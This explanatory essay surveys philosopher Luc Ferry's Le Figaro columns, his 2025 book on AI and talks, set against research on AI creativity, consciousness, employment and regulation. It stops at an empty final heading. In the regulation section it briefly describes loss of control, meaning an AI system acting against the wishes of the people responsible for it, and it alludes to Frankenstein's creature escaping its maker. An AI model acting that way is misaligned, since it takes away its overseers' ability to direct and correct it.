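# Luc Ferry's Le Figaro columns on ChatGPT and generative AI

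## Who is Luc Ferry, and what has he written about generative AI?

Luc Ferry, born in 1951 in Colombes, near Paris, is a French philosopher who has written many books for general readers. He was education minister from May 2002 to March 2004, in Jean-Pierre Raffarin's government under President Jacques Chirac, and was responsible for the law banning conspicuous religious symbols in state schools. He writes an opinion column in Le Figaro, a conservative Paris daily. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has discussed artificial intelligence in that column, in a book and in talks.

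Ferry's background is in philosophy and political science, not computing. He passed the agrégation, the competitive examination for teachers, in philosophy in 1975 and took a doctorate in political science in 1981. He then taught in Lyon and Caen before holding a professorship at Paris Diderot University from 1996 to 2011. He is a secular humanist who looks for the source of values in human beings rather than in God or nature. This has made him a severe critic of deep ecology and animal rights, which in his view give nature a moral standing that belongs to people. He has spent decades defending what sets humans apart from animals, so he has an obvious interest in machines that can write.

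Ferry first wrote at length about the new technologies in *La Révolution transhumaniste* (2016), six years before ChatGPT. The book deals with transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to improve human bodies and minds and to lengthen life. Its subtitle pairs "technomedicine" with the "uberisation" of the world, meaning the spread of online platforms that sell the services of people they do not employ. Ferry returns to medicine and work in his later book on AI, where he raises questions about immortality and firms without employees.

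### ChatGPT and the French press

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, after training on large collections of such material. ChatGPT uses a large language model (LLM), which processes text as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. In training, the model receives passages from a vast body of text and, at each point, computes a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better, so that it responds to requests rather than just continuing text. To write a reply, the model selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

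The program usually chooses the next token partly by chance. One method, top-k sampling, draws at random from the k most probable tokens. Another, top-p sampling, draws from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p. If, after "the cat slept on the", the model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.5, "bed" 0.3 and "roof" 0.1, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens, then a p of 0.75 leaves only "sofa" and "bed" in the draw. The same request can therefore produce different replies, which matters for any argument about whether such a program creates anything.

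ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was a free and updated version of GPT-3, a language system from 2020 that had become famous for an opinion piece in the Guardian arguing that AI would not destroy humanity. Boine and Castets-Renard explained in *Chat-GPT is the tree that hides the forest*, an article that first appeared in French, that debate about the promises and risks of LLMs had mostly stayed in technical circles until ChatGPT's release. By December more than a million people had tried it and were posting the computer code, meal plans, work presentations and essays it produced for them.

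Education was one of the first areas in France where ChatGPT caused alarm. Le Figaro, which has a circulation of about 317,000, put the subject on its front page on 10 February 2023. In that issue, Ferrand and Paturaud (2023) described a third-year law student at the Sorbonne, whom they called Paul, in *Le monde éducatif cherche la parade contre ChatGPT*. Paul had needed up to four hours to work out the plan of a *dissertation*, a formal essay that French teachers value highly, but with ChatGPT it took him a few minutes. Boissieu noted in *ChatGPT en philosophie ou le retour du débat entre Descartes et Pascal* that universities reacted in different ways and some banned the program. Boissieu also complained that not a day went by without AI in the media, and argued that essays from ChatGPT were not authentic thought.

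Philosophy teachers had a particular stake in generative AI, since French pupils write philosophy essays in their last year at the lycée. Le Coquil (2023) prepared a teaching file on AI for them, arguing combatively that a robot does not build an idle athlete's muscles and that no algorithm will do a lazy mind's thinking for it. Interest in ChatGPT also crossed political lines. In June 2023 the left-wing L'Humanité Magazine (2023) published a scientist's explanation of the program. According to the article, the illusion of talking to a human being was usually perfect, except that ChatGPT reminded users it was an AI whenever they wanted a personal opinion.

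Ferry, a columnist, had two backgrounds relevant to this subject, as a philosopher and as a former education minister. No statement by him from ChatGPT's first months has been found, so his immediate reaction to it is unknown.

### The Le Figaro columns

*Four Scenarios for a Post-Work World* (Ferry, 2026) considers what might follow if AI did away with most jobs. Le Figaro published the piece on 13 May 2026. The English title is a translation from Ground News, a news aggregator, which lists the headline with a one-sentence summary. The word "CHRONIC" before the summary is evidently a mistranslation of *chronique*, the French term for a signed column, and confirms that the piece is a column.

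The one-sentence summary starts from a prediction by Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and refers to four ways the world could change if it came true. Ground News credits the summary to Le Figaro, so an editor may well have written it. It is good evidence of the column's subject and starting point, but much weaker evidence of Ferry's opinion of either.

Ferry has very probably written other columns on AI between 2023 and 2026, since he has long discussed it in the paper. Their exact titles and dates have not been found, and this column should not be treated as representative of them all. It dates from May 2026, so it is not evidence of what he thought in 2023, when LLMs were far weaker and the French debate was mostly about homework.

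### The book of January 2025

Ferry (2025) treated the subject at much greater length in *IA : grand remplacement ou complémentarité ?*, which runs to 326 pages with bibliographical notes. Éditions de l'Observatoire published it in Paris on 15 January 2025, a little over two years after the release of ChatGPT. According to the publisher's summary, Ferry researched AI for ten years and spoke with the world's best specialists. That research would have begun around 2015, when he must have been working on *La Révolution transhumaniste*.

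The publisher's summary begins in 1997, when Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The publisher calls this the first time that a "soulless" machine surpassed human intelligence in its purest form, and says that nobody had foreseen the exponential progress since then. Both statements need correcting. Deep Blue won by examining some 200 million positions a second and scoring them with rules that its engineers and their chess advisers had tuned. Unlike an LLM, it did not learn from a mass of text, so the match is a landmark in the history of AI but a poor guide to how ChatGPT works. And the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known transhumanists, had been forecasting exponential progress towards human-level AI since the 1990s.

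In the summary, the publisher also claims that LLMs produce texts, images and videos that far surpass the work of the most talented humans. That was a very strong claim for January 2025, and the publisher cites no test or comparison to support it. The claim also uses "LLM" too broadly, because many of the programs that make images and videos are other kinds of generative AI. The publisher is similarly loose with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most definitions require an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks, but the publisher equates AGI with a "super-AI" that would outdo humans in every field, which is a higher bar. The publisher reports that most researchers expect it within a decade, but doesn't name a survey.

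Seven questions follow, which the publisher calls crucial for the future of the human species:

- why AI performs in ways that people did not expect
- whether companies will operate without employees
- whether AI can be creative in the arts and in literature
- whether machines can be conscious
- whether humanity is on the way to immortality
- how to regulate AI
- how to dispel fear by organising complementarity between AI and humans

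The publisher's wording presents jobs, creativity, consciousness and immortality as open questions, whereas the only question about regulation and complementarity is how to achieve them. The book therefore seems to rest on the assumptions that AI needs rules and that people can work with it, but that policy must bring this about because the technology won't do so by itself. This fits the publisher's complaint that no politician has yet grasped what is at stake. That complaint is exaggerated, since the European Union had adopted its AI Act, a law that sets duties according to risk, in 2024.

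### The choice in the title

The title translates as "AI: great replacement or complementarity?" *Grand remplacement* is a far-right slogan about immigration in French politics, but here it means machines replacing people. *Complémentarité* is Ferry's word for the opposite outcome, in which people and AI work together. The publisher's summary mentions Frankenstein, whose creature escapes its maker, and presents complementarity as the way to calm such fears.

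Other French writers on AI use the same phrase for machines, generally to reject it. *Penser l'intelligence artificielle*, edited by Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux (2026), collects about twenty contributions from philosophy, mathematics, political science and the arts. The editors explicitly oppose talk of a "great technological replacement" and focus instead on how automation affects democracy, attention and the use of language. Ferry, at least in his title, treats replacement as a serious possibility.

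Sociologists of work raise a different objection, which concerns how Ferry frames his question. A book review in La Vie des idées (2025) cites Antonio Casilli's finding that digital automation fragments work and moves it elsewhere, without replacing humans with machines on a large scale. The sociologist under review goes further, arguing that digital technology and then AI have changed workers' tasks and multiplied the ways in which they lose skill and control, while the workers themselves remain. This case doesn't fit clearly under either of Ferry's headings, because the workers haven't been replaced, but "complementarity" is too favorable a word for what has happened to them. How well the either/or in his title holds up therefore depends on what Ferry counts as working together and on who sets the terms.

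### The talk in Auxerre

Five months after the book's publication, Ferry was due to speak on the same theme in Auxerre, Burgundy, at the Abbaye Saint-Germain, a former Benedictine monastery that is now a museum and cultural centre. The abbey's *Saison 2025* (2025) lists his lecture, under the book's title, for Monday 16 June 2025 at 18:30.

The lecture was part of a series for the general public in which a speaker discusses a topical subject and then takes questions. Other guests that season included the chef Manon Fleury, on gastronomy, and the opinion researcher Jérôme Fourquet, on the state of France. In its announcement of Ferry's lecture, the Abbaye Saint-Germain reused the publisher's opening about Deep Blue and Kasparov but left out the claim that AI already outperforms the most talented humans. The abbey said Ferry would share his reflections on a revolution whose scale people still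 underestimate. The announcement gives the lecture's subject and date but doesn't record what Ferry said.

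## Does Ferry think generative AI is intelligent, creative or conscious?

It is unclear whether Ferry thinks machines can be creative or conscious, or whether his view has changed, because no text from 2023 or later has come to light in which he answers these questions himself. In the summary of Ferry's *IA* (January 2025), the publisher makes strong claims about how well machines perform but only asks whether they can be creative or conscious. Performance is a separate question from whether a machine has experiences, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov without knowing that it was playing chess. Creativity is a third question, and people who call a poem creative may mean either that it is new and good or something about how the poet came to write it.

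Ferry's May 2026 column starts from Gates's prediction that AI assistants and smart robots will eliminate 90% of jobs, which would require very capable machines. But Le Figaro's summary puts the prediction after an "if", so it is not evidence that Ferry thinks machines have reached that level or will reach it.

### Performance

The publisher doesn't quote Ferry in support of the claim that LLMs far surpass the most talented humans, and the evidence on writing available in January 2025 was against it. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2024) asked ten creative writing experts to judge 48 short stories, 12 from the New Yorker and 36 written by LLMs. The experts applied 14 yes-or-no tests of qualities such as originality and character development, and the LLMs' stories passed three to ten times fewer tests than the New Yorker stories. Those models dated from 2023, so the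 best models of January 2025 would probably have done better, but they had a large gap to close.

Ordinary readers judge AI poetry less harshly. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed 1,634 people poems by ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, alongside imitations by ChatGPT. The participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and a separate group rated the imitations higher. Porter and Machery suggest that non-expert readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. The program succeeded with these readers, but their preference is a weak basis for ranking it above Shakespeare.

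Expert opinion had begun to shift by the end of 2025. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had LLMs and graduates of writing programmes imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers clearly preferred the graduates' passages when the LLMs worked from instructions and examples. When the researchers trained ChatGPT further on one author's complete works, the experts preferred ChatGPT's passages. So an LLM could outdo trained writers at short imitations, but this doesn't show that it could outdo the authors it imitated.

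Longer pieces of work are a harder test. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including video animation, product design and architecture. The index measures how often evaluators judge the agent's result to be at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

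That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, and anyone who dismissed the publisher's claim as hype in early 2025 has reason to reconsider. But the evaluators still preferred the professional's work in most projects, and the professionals were working freelancers, not necessarily the most talented people in their fields. For complete commissions, the claim was far from true when the book appeared and still too strong in late 2026.

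The largest survey from the period also does not support the publisher's claim that most researchers expect AGI within a decade. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could fully take over every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the gap between the two answers is odd and a good reason not to rely heavily on either date.

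Forecasts have moved closer since then. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal article *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI, in the usual sense of the term, within two to three years. Hassabis is one executive with a product to build, so his view can't be taken as that of most researchers. The publisher may be right about the date, but it was wrong about what researchers believed.

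### Does performance amount to intelligence?

Strong results prove intelligence only if people agree on what intelligence is, and the philosopher Daniel Andler and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi think they don't. In *IA, quo vadis ?* (2025), they accept that examples are enough to check whether a computer can play chess or organise rubbish collection in Naples. But they argue that saying which human tasks will always be beyond a machine would require a definition of intelligence, and that the available ideas of it differ too much to yield one.

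They say AI's founders had two ambitions. One was to build a synthetic intelligence, as chemists make synthetic versions of natural substances, with a different origin but the same composition. The other was to build an *Ersatz*, a substitute that does the useful work of the original but may be quite unlike it inside. An *Ersatz* can fall short of human intelligence in unforeseen cases and surpass it in others, as in chess. The publisher's claim is about finished products (texts, images and videos), so even if it were true, it would show only that generative AI is an excellent substitute.

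Andler and Khamassi do insist that AGI requires some degree of autonomy, meaning the ability to set one's own goals and to choose and order one's own actions. They think a system needs autonomy to discover new problems as well as solve the ones people give it, and they allow that AGI may never come. A month before Ferry's book appeared, Andler argued more bluntly at the World Policy Conference (2024) that a fully autonomous thinking machine was neither realistic nor desirable, although he welcomed AI as a help with all sorts of tasks. Andler thus endorses something close to what Ferry calls complementarity, but doubts that anyone can build the machine that would make total replacement possible.

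Part of the autonomy condition looks weaker now. In July 2026 the left-wing magazine Regards published *L'IA rend fou*, a debate between the mathematicians Cédric Villani and Loucas Pillaud-Vivien. Pillaud-Vivien described programs such as Claude Code that start tasks, modify files and operate other software. These agents choose their own actions and put them in order. A person still normally sets the overall goal, so the case against AGI now rests mainly on whether a machine could set its own goals.

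Villani, who won the Fields Medal in 2010 and wrote a report on AI for the French president in 2018, rejects the word "intelligent" for a different reason. In an undated interview with the magazine of the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution, he defined an intelligent being as one that thinks and uses its experience and sensations to find a way through a problem. He argued that ChatGPT does none of this because it is a function in the mathematical sense, meaning a rule that assigns an output to each input. People are not functions, in his view, because they think and exist whether or not anyone asks them a question.

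The description of ChatGPT as a function is accurate, even though the program chooses its tokens partly by chance, because the same input always gives the same output if the random numbers count as part of the input. The step from "it is a function" to "it does not think" is doubtful, because calling something a function describes which outputs go with which inputs and leaves open what happens in between. A complete physical account of a human brain might also be a rule from inputs to outputs, and nobody would conclude that the person was not thinking. Villani's remark that people exist independently of any question is the stronger part of the argument, although it applies less well to an agent that works for hours on one instruction.

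Villani has not changed his mind as the technology has improved. In the debate published by Regards, he objected to saying that a program "thinks" when it wants nothing and seeks nothing, though he admitted that LLMs had transformed programming and impressed very experienced programmers. He also half-seriously defined AI as any electronic technique that attracts buzz and automates a task people would have thought reserved for humans. By that definition, a machine stops counting as AI once people get used to it, which explains why few people would now call Deep Blue intelligent.

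### Creativity and culture

Éric Sadin, a philosopher and longtime critic of digital technology, firmly denies that AI is creative. In an interview with Libération (2025) about his book *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, he said that after a given word, the machine selects the word that has most often followed it in the past. It therefore tends to reproduce what has already occurred rather than create something fully new. People, he said, use language by association. Each person connects thoughts differently and nobody knows what they are about to say, and Sadin thinks this is what makes language free.

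Ferry's argument depends on a mistaken account of how LLMs work. An LLM calculates the probabilities of the next token from the whole preceding passage, rather than looking up which word has most often followed the last one. It can do this for a passage nobody has written before, so even its most probable continuation can be new. The program also often draws at random among several likely tokens, so its users can't predict its exact words either. Unpredictability therefore doesn't distinguish people from LLMs, and it isn't enough for creativity, since dice are unpredictable too.

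Mathematics provides a stronger counterexample. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The proof passes the usual test of creativity, which is that the result be new and valuable. Someone may reply that creation also requires a person with something to express. That is a respectable position, but it makes creativity depend on consciousness, and no poem or proof could then settle whether AI is creative.

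Sadin's argument about the users of AI is stronger than his argument about the machine. He fears that people who delegate writing will lose the ability to express themselves in their own name. He told Libération, without giving figures, that masses of pupils had already given up writing, a practice that helps to form thought. Villani has a similar worry about motivation. He criticised experts who tell the young to stop studying, arguing that people who think less are less free and easier to manipulate. In the 2026 debate he added that AI could take away the pleasure of understanding. Neither argument depends on AI being bad at its work, and the temptation to let it write grows as its writing improves.

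For the arts, Sadin pointed to the AI-generated music flooding Spotify and to Hollywood actors' protests against an artificial actress. "Flooding" fairly describes the supply. Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in November 2025 that it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, over a third of all new deliveries. But these tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, so they were then more a nuisance to the platforms than competition for musicians.

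The evidence on complementarity is better, at least for writing. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and gave some of them access to plot ideas from an LLM. Readers found the stories by people with this access more novel and better written, and the least creative writers gained most. But these stories also resembled one another more. Complementarity may therefore benefit individual authors and still do some harm to a culture.

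### Consciousness

Ferry's humanism doesn't commit him to a view on machine consciousness, since a humanist could believe either that machines will never feel anything or that they might one day.

According to Andler and Khamassi, early AI researchers found their task so large that they set aside everything to do with inner life: consciousness, understanding, emotions and the sense of being the author of one's own actions. They regard these as essential parts of human cognition, so by leaving them out, researchers also gave up on synthetic intelligence and settled for a substitute. Progress since then has mostly meant success at tasks, which researchers could pursue without asking about consciousness. Such success, however impressive, is therefore poor evidence of consciousness.

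This history cannot prove that AI lacks consciousness. Evolution did not aim at consciousness either, yet animals have it, so consciousness might also appear in a complex enough system without anyone intending it.

A chatbot's statements about itself don't show whether it is conscious. An LLM learns from countless human descriptions of feelings and can produce more on request, including declarations of love. ChatGPT's reminders that it is only an AI prove nothing either, because developers train models to give such replies.

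Villani is certain that ChatGPT has no consciousness, no unconscious and no will, and again his reason is that it is just a function. The main objection comes from computational functionalism, the theory that performing the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) adopts this theory as a working assumption and checks AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a workspace that makes information available to the whole system. It concludes that no system of the time was conscious but finds no obvious technical barrier to building one with those features. Villani and Butlin's group agree that the ChatGPT of 2023 was not conscious, but they disagree about whether any computation could be enough for consciousness, which higher scores on tests of ability won't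 settle.

An essay in La Vie des idées (2025), published four weeks after Ferry's book, argues that the question is badly framed and that people face a new industrial revolution, not the arrival of an algorithmic consciousness. It draws on the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who complained that advertisers had taken over metaphors, including "artificial intelligence", that scientists had used legitimately in their models. Canguilhem thought this hid the people who make decisions behind an anonymous machine. This is a good objection to the publisher's talk of Frankenstein, which directs attention to the creature when companies decide how to build an LLM and where to use it. But it leaves open whether AI is conscious, since a machine could serve its owners' interests and also have experiences.

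## What does Ferry expect AI to do to jobs?

Ferry expects AI to remove more jobs than it creates, according to a newspaper report on a talk he gave in Brazil in November 2025. In 2019 he had told another Brazilian audience that job creation had no end. His Le Figaro column of May 2026 considers a world that has lost nine jobs in ten, but only as a hypothesis.

### The column and Gates's prediction

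The French title and text of Ferry's column have not been found, and Le Figaro's summary doesn't list the four scenarios. It is therefore unknown who owns the machines in each scenario, how people get an income, what they do with their time, and which outcome Ferry thinks is likely or good.

Gates has made similar predictions, but no known statement of his includes the 90% figure, so the number may be a paraphrase. Early in 2025 he told the television host Jimmy Fallon that within ten years the world would no longer need humans "for most things". Fortune (2025) reported that he also wondered whether people should work two or three days a week. That would cut a five-day week by 40 to 60%, and if everyone worked less, nobody would have to lose a job. In the same interview, according to The Nightly's *Bill Gates*, he made an exception for activities people will want to keep for themselves, such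 as playing baseball.

Gates was more cautious in a January 2026 letter, which Pringle (2026) reported for Fortune. He wrote that AI had begun to affect the job market and would affect it more over the next five years. He wanted governments to use 2026 to work out how to spread the wealth and how to deal with the important role jobs play in society.

Gates's essay of 26 August 2026 is closer to Ferry's premise, but it came out three months after the column. Gates wrote that many jobs would disappear forever, as ThePrint reported. He expects AI to outperform people at so much work that retraining won't be enough, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026). He therefore proposes "Human Reserved" jobs, which a society would leave to people even if machines could do them, much as it sets aside land for nature. He would also tax robots, according to Pringle's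 *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (2026). Both proposals assume that governments can still influence the outcome. Machines able to do 90% of jobs would take fewer than 90% of them if the law kept some for people.

### Ferry's change of mind

Ferry gave his earlier view in São Paulo, in the closing lecture of the 2019 season of the Brazilian series Fronteiras do Pensamento. He said that self-driving vehicles would put taxi, lorry and train drivers out of work, but he denied that work would end. According to Thomé, in *Sentidos da vida*, he cited the mobile phone as evidence. Nobody had carried one 25 years earlier, yet France had 80 million mobile subscriptions for 67 million inhabitants, and making and selling phones had created millions of jobs around the world. He concluded that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or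 not they work, was unnecessary, and he thought it would produce the worst society imaginable.

The phone example is good evidence that people keep wanting new things, but it doesn't show who will make them. Phones created jobs because companies needed people to design, assemble and sell them. If AI could design a new product and robots could assemble it, the product might sell just as well but create hardly any jobs.

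By 20 November 2025, when he spoke at a summit on AI ethics in Goiânia, Ferry had turned against the argument. The local newspaper O Popular (2025) reported his answer to people who say AI will create new jobs. He said these jobs, such as programming and cybersecurity, would require a high level of education and would not make up for the ones AI replaced. He also remarked that robots don't go on strike, which gives employers a reason beyond efficiency to prefer them. He warned that AI would take away many rewarding occupations, affecting people's identity and place in society.

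Ferry is pessimistic about who can fill the new jobs as well as how many there will be. A fifty-year-old translator can't easily become a security engineer. But programming is a doubtful example of a job that AI creates. Gaie and Langlois-Berthelot (2026) pointed out in *L'IA ne va pas supprimer l'emploi, elle va détruire les rentes* that agents can now write, test and even deploy code without help. If AI takes over much of the new work too, there is more reason for pessimism than Ferry gave.

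In Goiânia, Ferry predicted a net loss of jobs, but O Popular reports no number or date, so his remarks there don't commit him to the figure in his column. He also named several kinds of work that he expects people to keep.

No statement by Ferry on basic income after 2019 has been found. One of his two objections to it was that new jobs will always appear, which he no longer believes. The other could still hold, because a monthly payment replaces a wage but does little for someone who has lost an occupation that mattered to them.

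### Complementarity in the cockpit and the clinic

Ferry's clearest example of people and machines working together is the airline pilot, although he used it in 2019, before he wrote about complementarity. He said there would always be someone on board, but one pilot would be enough, so airlines would employ far fewer. The software would complement the remaining pilot and replace the other, so both halves of his book's title can be true of the same aircraft. An airline that went from two pilots per flight to one would need half as many pilots for the same flights, and it would keep them all only if cheaper tickets doubled the number of flights.

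Ferry's predictions are easier to check for medical diagnosis, where earlier forecasts can be compared with what happened. In 2019 he said that AI could diagnose diseases better than doctors, and O Popular's account of his 2025 talk lists diagnosis among the fields where AI is eliminating jobs. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The Conversation's *Radiologie : pourquoi l'IA n'a (toujours) pas remplacé le médecin* (2024) called such forecasts a false prophecy, because changes in the medical workforce and a growing number of scans had left too few radiologists.

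In complementary work of this kind, software marks a suspicious area on a scan. The radiologist compares it with the patient's history, decides what it means and takes responsibility for the decision. If the software lets each radiologist read 50% more scans, hospitals will need more radiologists only when the number of scans rises by more than 50%. Demand has held up so far, and The Times' *There's one field where AI means more jobs* uses radiology to reassure people who fear for human judgement. But radiology may be an exception, as the headline implies.

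There is also good evidence that AI complements office workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, and that the least experienced gained most. Higher productivity helps the agents who stay, but a company with a fixed number of complaints then needs fewer agents.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks such arrangements won't last. The Nightly quotes his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, in which he wrote that AI tools would augment human intelligence only temporarily and were "fundamentally labor replacing". Chess, the opening example in the publisher's summary of Ferry's book, supports his view. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but chess programs are now so good that a human partner adds almost nothing.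 If Suleyman is right, "organising" complementarity, as the publisher puts it, would eventually mean laws that keep people in jobs machines could do better, which is close to what Gates now proposes.

### What should children learn?

O Popular reported that in Goiânia Ferry recommended steering children towards professions that depend as much as possible on human relationships. He expects people to remain irreplaceable in looking after and teaching children, in creative work and even in some manual skills. He reasons that a machine may imitate emotion perfectly but cannot feel it, and that its opinions on values come from the people who trained it.

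This reasoning also depends on people being willing to pay for real feeling when a good imitation costs less. Parents of small children probably will be, but companies that need a contract translated probably won't. The advice on creative work is also hard to reconcile with the rest of O Popular's report, which lists literature and the visual arts among the fields where AI is already eliminating jobs. Manual skills are safe only while robots remain clumsy, and Ferry's premise includes smart robots.

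If many young people choose care and teaching, pay in those professions will fall unless families or the state spend much more on them.

Ferry does not appear to have proposed changes to the school curriculum or adult training in response to AI. His remark that the new jobs demand advanced education suggests that short retraining courses would help few of the people who lose their work. Gaie and Langlois-Berthelot raise a problem that better career advice at school wouldn't solve. Beginners learn by doing the first search, summary and draft, and employers can now give those tasks to AI. The two writers fear that companies which do so will run short of experts later, and they call for guided learning at work.

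### Saint-Paul's futures without work

The French economist Gilles Saint-Paul examined a similar hypothesis well before Ferry's column. The abstract of his original 2017 paper lists five scenarios, while CNRS News' *A World Without Work* (2018) presents six. Saint-Paul places them about 150 years ahead, whereas Gates was talking about the next ten years.

They all start from a calculation about wages. If a robot costs *c* euros an hour and fills *r* boxes an hour, each box costs the employer *c/r*. A person who fills *h* boxes an hour can earn no more than *h* × *c/r*. In Saint-Paul's example, a worker fills 20 boxes an hour and a robot that costs €10 an hour fills 40, so the worker's wage falls to €5. When engineers improve the robot to fill 80, the wage falls to €2.50. The worker is as productive as before but can no longer live on the pay. Earlier machines raised wages because they needed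 operators, but Saint-Paul's robots work without them.

| Scenario | Who owns the robots | How other people live |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare state | A few capitalists | On benefits, which the state pays for by taxing the owners |
| Society of rentiers | Families that saved and left their wealth to their children | In poverty, once the owners have voted benefits away |
| New Fordism | A small cartel of large companies | On good salaries for jobs that serve little purpose |
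| Roman Empire | A handful of very rich people | On handouts from the owners, in return for political support |
| War, famine and epidemic | The only survivors | They don't: wages fall below subsistence and the population collapses |
| The Matrix | Not specified | On low wages, with cheap food and virtual luxuries |

Saint-Paul thinks France could drift towards the welfare state, since its people save less than Germans and its government already redistributes a great deal. He adds that the weakness of this outcome is that owners can easily move a factory that has no workers to another country to escape the tax. The same objection applies to Gates's robot tax, unless many countries adopt it together.

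In the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026), an economist replying to Gates accepts that competition makes job losses unstoppable in sectors that sell worldwide. He would reserve tasks for people only in local services, where foreign competitors can't undercut them. For income, he prefers a negative income tax, under which the state tops up low earnings, with a bare minimum for those who choose not to work. He wants what people receive from society to stay linked to what they contribute. Ferry's 2019 hostility to basic income is compatible with such a scheme, which still rewards work but doesn't require wages high enough to live on.

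Ferry's four scenarios can't be matched with these six, but his views bear on two of them. In 2019 he would presumably have disliked the welfare state scenario, in which most people live on transfers. New Fordism gives everyone a job, with a salary and pointless meetings, but it would hardly restore the satisfaction and identity that Ferry said in 2025 people stood to lose. Saint-Paul and Ferry also differ on education. In Saint-Paul's robotised world, education no longer leads to higher pay, and people consume it for its own sake. He sees an advantage in this, because those who do well at school would lose their privileged position. Ferry's advice to parents assumes that a child's choice of profession will still matter.

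### Jobs exposed and jobs lost

Gaie and Langlois-Berthelot cite a study by the credit insurer Coface and the Observatoire des emplois menacés et émergents, according to which AI threatens nearly 5 million jobs in France by the end of the decade, or about one in six. The study estimates exposure, and a job is exposed when AI could do many of its tasks. Gaie and Langlois-Berthelot stress that exposure doesn't always lead to dismissal, since workers may instead become more productive or simply do other things. They add that some firms have rehired up to 32% of the people they had replaced with AI.

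We found no count of French jobs lost to AI. In *L'IA et l'emploi* (2025), the French economist Verdugo notes that unemployment in 2023 was the lowest since 1982, and he expects falling birth rates to make recruitment difficult in the coming decades. But 2023 was ChatGPT's first full year, too early for it to have had much effect on unemployment.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. The count is rough, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and because it leaves out jobs that employers decided not to fill. HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 and that payrolls fell by 6,000. Hiring had stalled,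 but an economy on its way to losing 90% of its jobs within a decade would probably look much worse by now.

Economists disagree about whether AI is already reducing young workers' employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A year later, Anil Gupta, a business professor at the University of Maryland, disputed Bill Gates's warning about job losses, arguing that hiring and entry-level data showed no disruption (UMD-Smith, *Smith's Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates' AI Job‑Loss Warnings*, 2026). If losses grew, Gupta would respond with a four-day week. National totals can hide a fall confined to young people in a few occupations, so the payroll study is a serious warning even if Gupta is right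 about the economy as a whole.

AI has also created American jobs, mostly of a kind Ferry didn't mention in Goiânia. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its trend, well over the number of layoffs companies have blamed on AI. These jobs generally require training in a trade rather than the advanced education Ferry spoke of. But many will end when the data centres are finished, and few of the graphic designers and marketing staff whose work AI threatens are likely to take them.

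## How does Ferry think AI should be regulated?

Ferry thinks AI needs rules, but he has no known detailed proposal for generative AI. In the summary of his *IA* (January 2025), the publisher asks how to regulate AI but doesn't answer. His only known position on a specific danger comes from the headline of a Le Figaro column published around the end of January 2025, on "the mortal danger of open source and deepfakes". Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos that use AI to imitate real people convincingly.

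Ferry was interested in regulation before ChatGPT. In *La Révolution transhumaniste* (2016), he looked for a middle way between banning new technologies and allowing everything, and worried that these technologies were developing too fast for democracies to keep up. The book indicates his general approach, but not the rules he would want for LLMs.

Deepfakes are a form of misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm. Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The publisher's summary touches on this with Frankenstein, but attributes the comparison to other people. Ferry doesn't seem hostile to the technology as such. In April 2025, the Revue des Deux Mondes introduced an interview with him by writing that the AI revolution fascinated him (as listed by Ground News, 2025).

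### The pause letter and later warnings

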